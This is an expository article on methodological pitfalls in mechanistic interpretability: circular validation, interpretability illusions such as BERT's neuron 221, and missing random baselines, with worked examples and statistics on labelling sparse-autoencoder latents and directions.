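# Circular Validation, Interpretability Illusions and Missing Random Baselines in Mechanistic Interpretability

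## What interpretability researchers claim, and three ways the evidence can fail

Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. The designers of a language model specify how it learns, but not what it learns. Testers can observe that the finished model answers a question correctly, but interpretability researchers want to know which internal computation produced the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes behavioural work, which treats the model as a black box, from mechanistic work, which examines the numbers the model computes and the parameters that produce them.

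Many of the field's results are short claims about parts of a network, for instance that one unit detects French text and another responds to dates. Such claims are easy to produce but hard to check. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that there is no agreed list of what the parts of a language model trained on ordinary text represent. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect tests.

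### Activations, neurons, directions and latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, and that list is the token's activation at that layer. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but suppose a toy layer has only three, and the token "judge" in some sentence has the activation (3, 2, 4). A neuron is one position in the list, so the first neuron has the value 3 on this token.

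A direction combines neurons. Formally it is a unit vector: a list as long as the activation, whose squared entries add up to 1. A token's score on a direction is the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. On the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), "judge" scores

0.6 × 3 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 1.8 + 0 + 3.2 = 5.

A token with the activation (4, 5, −3) has a higher value on the first neuron but scores 2.4 + 0 − 2.4 = 0 on this direction. A neuron is a special case of a direction, and the first neuron is the direction (1, 0, 0).

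Researchers moved from neurons to other directions because single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction and letting these directions overlap somewhat. This works as long as only a few of the properties are present at once.

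A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding those directions. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first one as

activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction from a large learned dictionary, each f is the strength of that direction on the current token, and b is a constant offset. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and, in the common version, penalises large values of f, so most are zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues broke down a layer of 512 neurons this way, using 4,096 directions in the run they studied most closely and 131,072 in their largest. In the toy layer, with b at zero, two directions are enough: (3, 2, 4) = 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 2 × (0, 1, 0).

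Each unit of a sparse autoencoder is called a latent. Its encoder computes f by taking a weighted sum of the activation, adding a bias and replacing any negative result with zero. The latent "fires" when f is above zero, and it then adds its decoder direction d, scaled by f, to the rebuilt activation. The encoder's weights and the decoder direction can differ, so the question of when a latent fires is separate from the question of what it contributes. Many papers call latents "features", a word also used for whatever the network itself represents. This makes it easy to assume without evidence that latents are what the network represents.

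### How a latent gets its label

To label a latent, a researcher runs a large body of text through the network, records the latent's value on every token and sorts the results. The passages with the highest values are the latent's top-activating examples. A person or a language model reads them and writes a label, which is a short description of what they share. If the top passages for the latent with direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) are about judges overturning sentences and tribunals dismissing claims, the label might be "court rulings". The researcher then scores the label by asking someone who knows nothing else about the latent to guess where it fires, and comparing the guesses with the recorded values.

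OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* automated the whole sequence. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every neuron in the older model GPT-2 and scored the explanations. *C²R* (2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, uses a typical recent version. It sampled 128 latents from each autoencoder and had one language model label each latent from 15 passages. A separate model then used the label to predict whether the latent would fire on each of 15 other passages.

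Every step can introduce error. The researcher chooses the text, the number of passages and the reader, and both human and machine readers are good at finding something a dozen passages have in common.

### Three claims of rising strength

A researcher who labels a latent "court rulings" may mean only that the label predicts when the latent fires. Because this is a claim about correlation, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) places phrases such as "activates on" and "fires when" on the lowest rung of its ladder of evidence. Supporting the claim requires passages that the labeller never saw, including some on which the latent should stay silent. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues set a strict version of this test, in which the unit should fire on all and only the texts that refer to the concept. The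 "court rulings" latent would fail if it were silent on rulings in family law or fired on a tennis umpire's decision. Top-activating examples reveal little about either failure because they leave out texts on which the latent fires weakly or not at all. Lamsiyah and colleagues accordingly rate a label that rests on selected activating examples as weak evidence and one that predicts unseen positive and negative examples as moderate. For the stronger grade, they want near misses like the umpire's decision and a check that the label does not fit similar latents just as well.

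A bolder claim is that the latent matches a unit of the network's own representation, meaning that the network already had a dedicated direction for court rulings before the autoencoder was trained. Accurate prediction does not establish this, because the same activations can be decomposed in many ways. The toy activation (3, 2, 4) can be rebuilt exactly as 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 2 × (0, 1, 0), as three neurons with the values 3, 2 and 4, or as a single direction pointing straight at it with a strength of about 5.39. Favoring few active latents over millions of tokens narrows the choice, but the researchers who designed the autoencoder chose that preference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that one can sometimes read a property's value off the activations even though the data do not determine the underlying directions.

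Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are really composed of such features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, but they took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a hint that networks are composed of them. Recurrence is useful evidence, and so is a label that holds on varied text. It also matters whether the same procedure finds equally good latents in a network that has learned nothing. None of these checks is conclusive. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a latent can recur across separately trained dictionaries without its label being right, and that an autoencoder can split one concept over several latents, so a well-tested label may describe only a fragment of the concept.

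The strongest claim is that the network uses the latent's direction to produce its output. To establish this, the researcher has to intervene by changing the latent's value while the network runs, leaving everything else in place, and checking whether the output shifts as the label implies. Removing a latent labeled "court rulings", for example, should worsen the model's predictions on legal text but not on recipes. Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature requires that its activity both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. They also recommend comparing the effect with that of removing random components of matched size, since removing almost any part of a network may change its output somewhat.

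Even when an edit cleanly changes the output, it may do so through a pathway that is inactive in the unedited network, as Lamsiyah and colleagues show with a small worked example. Researchers can also miss a direction that the network does use, because removing it may have no visible effect if another pathway does the same job.

Shi and colleagues use a finer scale with six levels, from a property that some decoder can read off the activation to an account that predicts the network's behaviour under changes the account was not fitted to. They stress that success at one level does not imply success at another. In practice, overclaiming tends to happen in the wording. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* counts the step from sparse autoencoder evidence to "the model represents X" as an overstatement of two rungs on a three-rung ladder.

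### Circularity, illusions and missing baselines

Circular validation means testing an explanation with the same data, metric or judge that helped to find it. For example, a researcher reads twenty passages on which a latent fires, notices that they all mention rain, and labels the latent "rain". She then tests the label on the same twenty passages and reports that it is correct on all of them.

The remedy is to test the label on held-out data, meaning examples the researcher did not use to form it. If the same language model writes and grades the label, she also needs an independent judge, because an unusual interpretation of "rain" can affect both steps even when the passages are new.

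An interpretability illusion is an explanation that looks convincing under one test but does not describe what the network represents or uses. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for directions whose apparent meaning changed between datasets. Labellers should still worry most about this kind of illusion, in which a label holds on only one kind of text. Suppose a direction's top sentences in a collection of recipes all concern baking, and the label "baking" also does well on held-out recipes. The same direction's top sentences in a collection of contracts could still concern deadlines.

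Multi-distribution labelling reveals this. The researcher labels the direction separately on each kind of text, without consulting the other labels, and then checks whether the labels agree. If they disagree, the direction may still be meaningful. It might represent stretches of time, which both baking and deadlines involve, and that would be a new hypothesis to test on a third collection. But the label "baking" was wrong as a general description, and testing it on more recipes would not have revealed the error.

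The third way the evidence can fail is a missing random baseline. Suppose a team finds readable labels for 70 of its 100 latents and presents them as concepts the network has learned, but never runs the same procedure on 100 random directions. If the procedure would have produced readable labels for 68 of those, the team's result is little evidence that the network learned these concepts.

A random baseline is the score a procedure gives when something random replaces the part said to matter. Without it, readers can't tell whether the score of 70 is high. Barez and colleagues list random directions among the baselines to choose before applying a method. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* also calls for routine randomised comparisons, because high label scores do not by themselves guarantee that a method has recovered anything the network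 learned. Beating chance is not enough either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scan study that found apparent social emotion in a dead fish, points out that an effect can be large relative to chance but not relative to a network with randomised weights.

### Why one remedy does not replace another

Even a strict held-out test needs a random baseline, because a random direction can also produce high, repeatable scores. Suppose a random number generator picks the direction (0.36, 0.48, 0.8) for the toy layer. Training did not shape this direction, and nobody found it in the network. Yet "judge" scores 0.36 × 3 + 0.48 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.24 on it, slightly more than on the latent's direction, and will score 5.24 every time the network processes that sentence.

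The random direction therefore ranks all passages in a fixed order. Networks tend to give similar texts similar activations, so the top passages are likely to resemble one another, and a labeller will often find a common feature to describe. New passages from the same source follow the same pattern, so the label predicts their scores and passes its held-out test. The test cannot show that this direction is special to the network, because many other directions might have done as well. A larger held-out set only makes the researcher more certain of the correlation between label and score.

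Labelling on several kinds of text will catch some of these directions but not necessarily all. A random direction may correlate by chance with a broad property such as sentence length, and so get the same label on recipes, contracts and novels.

The random baseline also doesn't replace the other remedies. A latent might outscore a thousand random directions on recipes and still need a different label on contracts. If a researcher scores every direction, random or not, on the passages that suggested its label, all the scores will be too high. The latent may still outscore the random directions, but its score won't show how well its label predicts its activations on new passages.

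*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws a related distinction between noisy estimates, gaps between what researchers measure and what they claim, and cases where several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well. Ordinary statistics can deal with the first, and comparison with randomised systems can deal with much of the second. Neither resolves the third, which may remain even after all three remedies are applied. A latent can predict unseen text, keep its label across corpora and outperform every random direction, and still be one of several equally good ways of dividing up the same activations.

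## Labelling a direction from its strongest examples

Long before anyone labelled latents in language models, researchers described the units of image networks from the images that scored highest on them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues also tried this with random directions in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Using a handwritten-digit classifier and AlexNet, which classifies photographs, they ranked images not seen in training, first by their values on single units and then by their dot products with random vectors in the same layer.

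The lists for random directions looked about as coherent as the others. One random direction in AlexNet had white dogs at the top, and another had dogs with brown heads. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that there is no distinction between individual high-level units and random combinations of them.

Their evidence supports a weaker claim. The paper prints a few rows of images for each kind of direction, with captions that record the authors' own impressions. Nobody judged the rows blind, counted the directions that had no theme, or compared the rows with rows of randomly chosen images. The images were new to the network, but the authors used the same images to come up with each description and to support it. The figures show that a random direction can look meaningful, but not how often it does or whether units would do better on a stricter test.

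### A stricter test on image networks

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) replaced the reader with images in which people had already marked where each of 1,197 concepts appears, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each unit, they found the image regions where its value was in its top 0.5%. They then compared those regions with the regions marked for each concept, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04.

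Zhou and colleagues next rotated one of AlexNet's late layers, replacing its 256 units with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. The rotation loses no information because it is reversible. When they retrained the upper layers on the rotated values, the network classified scenes almost as accurately as one retrained on the original values (51.7% against 51.9%). But the rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts. With partial rotations, the layer had fewer detectors the further it was rotated.

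Some of the examples explain how this result and that of Szegedy and colleagues can both hold, though they seem to contradict each other. For a few concepts, such as heads, the top image patches of a rotated direction looked highly consistent. But when Zhou and colleagues scored the same direction over the whole collection, it matched the concept less well than a single unit did, a difference that the top patches alone would not have revealed.

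The 80% figure is limited because the test doesn't count random directions that match something outside its list of 1,197 concepts, and because an overlap of 0.04 is a low threshold for calling anything a detector. The test is still much better than looking at rows of pictures, and its results clearly favour the units over random directions.

### Neuron 221 and the blind comparison

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the question in BERT-base, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT places a special marker in front of each input, and researchers often use the marker's final-layer activation, a list of 768 numbers, as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues computed these summaries for 624,712 sentences from four corpora, so they could rank the sentences in each corpus by how strongly they activated any neuron or direction.

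Their main example is neuron 221. The sentences that activate it most strongly share an obvious theme within a single corpus, but across the corpora they support three incompatible interpretations of the neuron.

Annotators looked for patterns in sets of sentences to test how common this is. Each set contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, the sentences that most strongly activated a random direction, or sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set without knowing which kind it was. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard choice for proportions from small samples.

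| Origin of the sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | 95% interval | Annotators disagreed | Neither saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 61–91% | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 66–91% | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 5–31% | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

Random directions did as well as neurons at appearing to show patterns. For each of the 33 random directions, at least one annotator thought they saw a pattern. Without this comparison, the 80% for neurons would have looked like good evidence that neurons represent concepts.

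Bolukbasi and colleagues gave no confidence intervals, as Shi and colleagues point out. This omission matters more for the comparison between neurons and random directions than for the one between ranked and random sentences. Sentences ranked by neurons beat random sentences by 66 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 41 to 80. Random directions beat neurons by about 2 points, with an interval from 23 points in favour of random directions to 18 points in favour of neurons. The experiment therefore rules out the possibility that neurons are readable while random directions look like noise, but it does not rule out a moderate advantage for neurons. Reliably detecting a true difference between 80% and 90% would require about 200 sets of each kind.

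It is also unclear how many neurons the 25 neuron sets came from. Bolukbasi and colleagues report an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron across corpora, but if each set came from a different neuron, no neuron could have more than one pattern. The published table divides the sets among the four corpora as 5, 8, 6 and 6. A neuron has only one list of strongest sentences per corpus, so the corpus with eight sets implies at least eight neurons. If the 20 sets with patterns came from exactly eight neurons, and no neuron showed the same pattern twice, the average would be 20 / 8 = 2.5. This is only one possible reconstruction, and the average may instead come from annotations outside the table.

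The intervals above treat every set as independent evidence. If the neuron sets come from eight or so neurons, several sets share a neuron, and the real uncertainty about BERT's 768 neurons is probably wider. An average of 2.5 patterns from so few neurons is also rough, but it is enough to show that neuron 221 is not the only one whose meaning changes between corpora.

### Why the top of almost any ranking has a theme

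Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to separation between the corpora, clustering within each corpus, and annotators' readiness to see patterns. Clustering is the main cause, and simple geometry explains why it affects random directions as much as neurons.

Think of the activations of a corpus as a cloud of points. Sentences on similar subjects, or with similar form, lie near one another, so the cloud has clumps. The activation of any sentence is the centre of its clump plus the sentence's own deviation from that centre. Dot products add up in the same way, so on a direction u

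score = (centre of the clump · u) + (deviation of the sentence · u).

Projecting a vector onto a random direction keeps only a small part of its length, typically 1/√n in a layer with n dimensions, or about 1/28 for BERT's 768. The projection shrinks the distances between clumps and the spread within them by the same factor. So however many dimensions the layer has, the distance between clumps relative to their width is the same along a typical random direction as it is on average over all directions.

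Most clumps overlap along a single direction, so the middle of the ranking mixes subjects. But some clump has to lie furthest out, and its sentences are more likely than any others to rank at the top.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose a corpus has 100 clumps of 1,000 sentences each. Suppose the clump centres are normally distributed around the overall average, and the sentences are normally distributed around their own centres with about the same spread. Along a random direction, the furthest clump's centre is then typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the next one about 2.1. About five of the ten highest-scoring sentences in the corpus will come from the furthest clump, compared with an expected 0.1 in a random draw of ten. If the centres lie twice as far from the overall average, nearly nine of the top ten will come from that clump.

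A reader who sees that five or nine of a direction's ten strongest example sentences are about football will label the direction "football". The label correctly describes a cluster of sentences, but the direction itself may have no special relation to football.

The label changes with the corpus for the same reason. A different corpus has different clumps, and the one that happens to lie furthest along the direction may consist of questions about tax. More text from the first corpus only adds sentences to the same clumps.

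### Evidence for the clumps

Sentences do form clusters in models of this kind. *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) describes a test on 10,000 sentences from five domains. The researchers averaged each sentence's token activations into one vector, then clustered the vectors without using domain labels. The clusters matched the true domains for up to 87.7% of the sentences with five clusters and up to 89.9% with fifteen. This supports the claim that different corpora occupy different regions of the space, and it helps explain why a ranking restricted to one corpus can have a theme that another corpus lacks.

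To test for clustering on a finer scale, Bolukbasi and colleagues computed a locality score, which measures how much a direction's strongest sentences come from the same neighbourhood of the space. The score was 0.026, against a comparison value of 0.010. It has no natural scale, so the useful figure is the ratio, 2.6. This fits the geometric account, but we cannot tell from it how much of the annotators' agreement comes from clustering.

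If clumps make top examples look coherent, then the top examples of a direction aimed at a clump should look more coherent than a neuron's. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) grouped the activations of an image network into clusters and used the cluster centres as directions. They scored each direction by the average similarity of its top five images, as measured by a second network. The cluster directions scored higher than the neurons, as this account predicts.

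They then repeated the analysis on untrained versions of the network and again found that cluster directions scored higher than neurons. We would expect this if much of the clustering comes from the images, because two photographs with the same colours and textures remain similar after a pass through random weights. A direction's top examples can therefore look coherent because the inputs are similar, even if the network has not learned any concept. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a related result for the label scores of sparse autoencoders.

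Klindt and colleagues' score is a stand-in for human judgement, and it agreed with people only moderately well, mainly in the network's early layers. Their directions were chosen to point at clusters, while those in the BERT experiment were random. Their experiment indicates that clusters produce coherent lists, and the BERT experiment indicates that a random direction is usually enough to produce a readable one.

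The length of an activation can also make unrelated directions produce similar lists. A dot product depends on a vector's length as well as its angle to the direction, so inputs with unusually long activations reach the extremes of many rankings. In work on search engines, *Understanding and Improving Proximity Graph based Maximum Inner Product Search* (2019) reports an exact search for the ten items with the largest dot product for each of 1,000 queries, on four datasets. The longest 5% of items filled between 87.5% and 100% of the top-ten places.

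The advantage of a long vector is easy to underestimate because it hardly shows in a comparison of two items. If two inputs have scores on a random direction that average zero, and one activation is 20% longer than the other, the longer one scores higher only half the time. But it is about 13 times as likely as the shorter one to exceed four of the shorter one's standard deviations, and in a large corpus only scores that extreme reach the top ten. Accordingly, the bias grew with the size of the dataset in the search experiments. BERT's final layer ends with a normalisation step that evens out lengths to some extent, so this effect probably matters more at points in a network without such a step. Ranking by cosine removes the effect because it divides out the length.

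### How much the annotators contributed

People find patterns in random sentences too. Both annotators saw a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets, and only one annotator saw a pattern in another 11. At least one annotator therefore saw a pattern in 15 sets, or about half.

Requiring both annotators to agree lowers the false alarm rate to 14%. The upper end of the interval, 31%, is still far below the rates for ranked sentences, so a tendency to see patterns cannot explain why random directions reached 82%. The annotators were mostly right that the ranked sentences had something in common.

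A more careful annotator, or a stronger language model in the same role, will describe the football clump more accurately but will be just as wrong about the direction. Relying on one annotator is also risky without random sets for comparison, because a researcher could not tell how often that annotator finds themes in random sets. The two annotators here found them in about a third of random sets on average.

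### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

BERT's directions can still have meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept by how much of the space they cover. A global concept follows a direction across all text, so moving along the direction always means more of the concept. A dataset-level concept holds throughout one corpus but not in others. A local concept holds only in a small region, such as the cluster of examples at the far end of a ranking.

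Suppose the sentences that score highest on a direction are all about football. The direction might track football in any English text, or only in a corpus of news reports. It might also merely point towards a cluster of match results, while its ordering of all other sentences is unrelated to sport. The top examples look the same in all three cases, so a researcher has to look further down the ranking and at other corpora to tell them apart.

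Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for global concepts without using annotators, by checking whether a given token becomes steadily more common, or steadily rarer, as a neuron's activation rises. With five activation levels, the token's five frequencies can come in 5! = 120 orders, of which two are monotonic (always rising or always falling). If the order were random, the chance of a monotonic result in one corpus would be 2/120, or about 1.7%.

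In all four corpora, 1.9% of neuron and token pairs were monotonic. The rate expected by chance is 1.7% for a single corpus, but for four independent corpora it is (1/60)⁴, or about one in 13 million. If the trend must also go in the same direction every time, it is 2 × (1/120)⁴, or about one in 104 million. The observed rate is more than 200,000 times both four-corpus chance rates.

The corpora all contain English and pass through the same network, so they are not truly independent. This does not undermine the result, because the test is meant to detect that shared structure. Some directions in BERT have a stable relation to the presence of a word across quite different kinds of text.

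It is less clear what this shows about neurons. The four corpora average about 156,000 sentences each, or some 31,000 for each of five equal levels. With so many sentences, even a trend too faint to justify a label can come out monotonic. The chance rate also assumes that the frequencies are in random order, which is different from measuring how often random directions pass the test. Suppose sentences with a certain word have activations shifted, on average, by some fixed vector. The word will then tend to become more or less common along any direction that is not at right angles to the shift. Random directions could therefore pass the test, so it supports the existence of global directions without showing that neurons differ from random directions.

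### How far the BERT result carries

The experiment used one model, one layer and one kind of activation, and each choice may have helped random directions do as well as neurons.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains why the layer matters. In some parts of a network, an operation treats each coordinate separately, for instance by setting negative values to zero. This makes training more likely to align features with individual neurons, and the paper calls the coordinates there a privileged basis. Elsewhere, one could rotate all the activations and adjust the neighbouring weights without changing what the network computes, so there is no reason to expect single coordinates to match features. The AlexNet layer that Zhou and colleagues rotated is of the first kind. BERT's final sentence summary is closer to the second, because no such operation acts directly on it.

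This partly reconciles the results, and a study of another language model reported a similar finding. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) measured how well automatic labels predicted activations in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. Single coordinates there were no more interpretable than random directions. This may not hold for neurons inside the layers, because the model applies an operation to each of them separately, which it does not do in the residual stream.

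Even in the residual stream, "no better than random" may be slightly too strong. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared 12 language models on 627 sentences. They matched each unit in one model with the most strongly correlated unit in another, checked the match on held-out sentences, and then repeated the procedure after a random rotation. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original units and 0.25 after rotation, a small difference that appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The original units also matched human brain responses and a range of linguistic properties better than the rotated ones did. An experiment with 25 neuron sets and 33 random directions could not have detected an advantage that small.

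Another limitation is that the activations were for whole sentences. These combine subject, style and form, which gives an annotator many possible themes to notice. Researchers who label latents usually rank individual tokens in context, where a pattern can be very concrete. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found latents that fired only on apostrophes, or only on the word "the". The geometric argument also applies to token activations, since they form clumps too, but the rates of 80% and 82% may be different for tokens.

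BERT also differs from current chat models in reading a sentence in both directions rather than only from left to right. In the domain-clustering experiments, models of BERT's type separated the domains better than left-to-right models. If these clusters cause the illusion, the illusion may be weaker in left-to-right models, at least for whole sentences.

Researchers still rely on strongest examples. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) also point out that the best passages in a corpus may activate a direction only weakly, or only incidentally while being about something else. They tested this on Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 language model, using directions whose meaning they knew in advance. They computed a direction for each of 334 concepts by taking the average activation on 48 texts that expressed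 the concept and subtracting the average on 48 that did not. They then searched 10 million tokens of web text for the eight passages best aligned with each direction, and asked a language model to pick the right concept out of ten.

The judge succeeded for 61% of the directions when given passages from the corpus search, and for 99% when given eight new texts about the concept, so the problem was the passages rather than the judge. A corpus search can therefore return misleading examples for a direction that has a clear meaning, as well as make a meaningless direction look meaningful. Replacing the passages with text that a specially trained model wrote to match the direction raised the success rate from 61% to 96%.

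Written examples of this kind cannot always replace corpus passages, however. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that an automatic labeller described sparse autoencoder latents less well from the written texts than from ordinary corpus passages. The written texts were also less varied. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats strongest examples as correlational evidence that other methods have to supplement.

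## Testing a label on data that did not suggest it

The top-activating examples of almost any direction will suggest some label, so they cannot also be evidence that the label is right. Few people would dispute that a label should be tested on held-out data, but it is easy to break this rule without noticing.

### How a test becomes circular

The simplest mistake is to test a label on the examples that suggested it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes a common version, in which human raters judge whether the label applies to a neuron's strongest examples. This measures only recall, the share of those examples that the label covers. If a neuron fires on pictures of pets, the label "animals" covers all of them and gets a perfect score, even though the neuron does not fire on bears or flamingos.

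Papers that report held-out tests sometimes do not rule out testing a label on the same passages that suggested it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studies how much label scores depend on details of the procedure, and describes its test passages as held out. But its labeller normally read the ten passages that activated each latent most strongly, and one of its tests also used the ten strongest passages as its firing examples. The paper does not explain how the two sets differ.

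A result can be circular even when every label is tested on new passages. Suppose a team scores 1,000 labelled latents on held-out text and then reports the average score of the best ten. Those ten scored highest partly by luck, so the average is too high. Benchmarks have the same problem when they use one set of probes (small classifiers trained on activations) both to choose latents and to score them.

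A similar issue arises in research on circuits. A circuit is a set of network components that researchers propose is responsible for some behaviour. Most methods for finding circuits use activation patching, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). For example, a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then copies one component's activation from the first run into the second and measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Components with large effects go into the circuit. Under the definition in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), the circuit is faithful if the model can still do the task when researchers corrupt every connection outside it.

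Researchers who find a circuit by patching often test it by patching again, with the same prompts and the same measure of success. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) points out that switching the measure from the model's raw output scores to its probabilities can change how components rank in importance. It also describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods were too different to compare directly. A circuit found by patching needs a test that it could fail for a different reason, such as one that uses new prompts, uses another measure, or checks a prediction about the network's weights. Patching can also create illusions, which need separate controls.

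The same language model may both write a label and grade it. GPT-4 did both in OpenAI's original work, and Llama 3.1 70B did both in the main experiments of *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). A grader that interprets a label the same way as the labeller will never expose an ambiguity in it. For example, Huang and colleagues quote a GPT-4 label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", that does not make clear whether question marks count.

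Neuroscientists call this family of errors circular analysis or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines it as using the same data first to characterise the variables and then to draw statistical inferences about them. The best-known warning is a 2009 paper on brain imaging by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues. In that field, a researcher might search thousands of locations for those that respond to a task, then use the same scans to report how strongly they respond. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* gives an example from electrical recordings, in which researchers chose the time windows for their analysis after looking at the difference between the waves.

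### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Most automated tests of labels use simulation, detection or fuzzing. OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023, and Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing as alternatives that need less compute.

In simulation, a language model takes the label and a passage and predicts how strongly the neuron or latent will fire on each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded values. For example, the label might be "court rulings" and the passage "The court overturned the ruling", with one token per word. If the recorded values are 0, 2, 8, 0 and 0, and the model predicts 0, 0, 9, 0 and 1, the correlation is 0.95. If the model instead predicts 1 for "overturned" and 9 for "ruling", the correlation drops to −0.22, even though the label correctly identifies the passage as one where the latent fires.

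In detection, the grader reads the label and a shuffled batch of passages, then decides whether each passage activates the latent. It does not have to identify which token the latent fires on. Paulo and colleagues used passages of 32 tokens in batches of five. The score is the grader's accuracy, or a related measure, over equal numbers of passages that do and do not activate the latent.

In fuzzing, the researcher marks tokens in each passage. In some passages the latent fired on the marked tokens, and in others it did not. The grader then decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. This tests whether the label describes the right tokens, without requiring the grader to find them.

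The procedures can give the same label very different scores. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that fires on "is" in certain formal sentences and was labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the marked words were indeed such verbs, but 0.43 on detection, because many sentences contain "is" and one can't tell from the label which of them activate the latent. Another latent, labelled as web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Recognising that a marked piece of a web address fits that label is much easier than predicting which piece the latent fires on.

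The newer methods are appealing largely because they cost less. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B, on 100 passages each, would cost $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600, or $18,700 if the researcher could not read the model's internal probabilities. Since fuzzing and detection fail in different ways, it makes sense to run both.

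### How much selection can add to a score

A common summary of a detection test is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen firing example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen silent one, with ties counting as half. A perfect label scores 1, and an uninformative one scores 0.5 on average.

Individual worthless labels will land above or below 0.5 by luck. If a label gives the grader no information, every ordering of *m* firing and *n* silent examples is equally likely, and the standard deviation of the AUROC is

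√((*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)).

*Semantic Regexes* (2025), a paper on writing labels in a structured language, used 50 firing and 50 random examples in its detection and fuzzing tests. At that sample size, the standard deviation of a worthless label's score is √(101 / 30,000), or about 0.058, so a single worthless label would rarely score above 0.62.

The best of many worthless labels can score well above 0.5 by chance. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Worthless labels here have a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.058, so the best of 1,000 should score about 0.5 + 3.24 × 0.058 = 0.69. On fresh examples, that label's expected score is 0.5.

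| Worthless labels tried | Expected best AUROC, 50 firing and 50 silent | Expected best AUROC, 500 firing and 500 silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Larger tests reduce the problem but do not remove it. A team can also run into it without labeling 1,000 latents, because trying ten wordings of one label, or ten prompts for the grader, and keeping the best has a similar effect. The effect is smaller if the versions tend to succeed and fail together.

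Scores for real labels paired with latents at random vary more than this calculation implies. Paulo and colleagues scored such labels on 100 firing and 100 silent examples per latent, and the middle half of the detection scores ran from 0.45 to 0.58. Coin-flip answers would give a middle half of about 0.48 to 0.52. Some of the random labels probably fitted their latents a little by accident, as when a label about sport is paired with a latent that fires on news reports. This fit is real and would persist on fresh examples from the same source.

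Good labels score lower on fresh data too. The size of the drop depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between latents rather than luck. Suppose the average latent scores 0.75, and lasting differences and luck contribute equally to the variance. A latent that scored 0.90 should then score about 0.825 on fresh data, since half of its lead over the average was luck.

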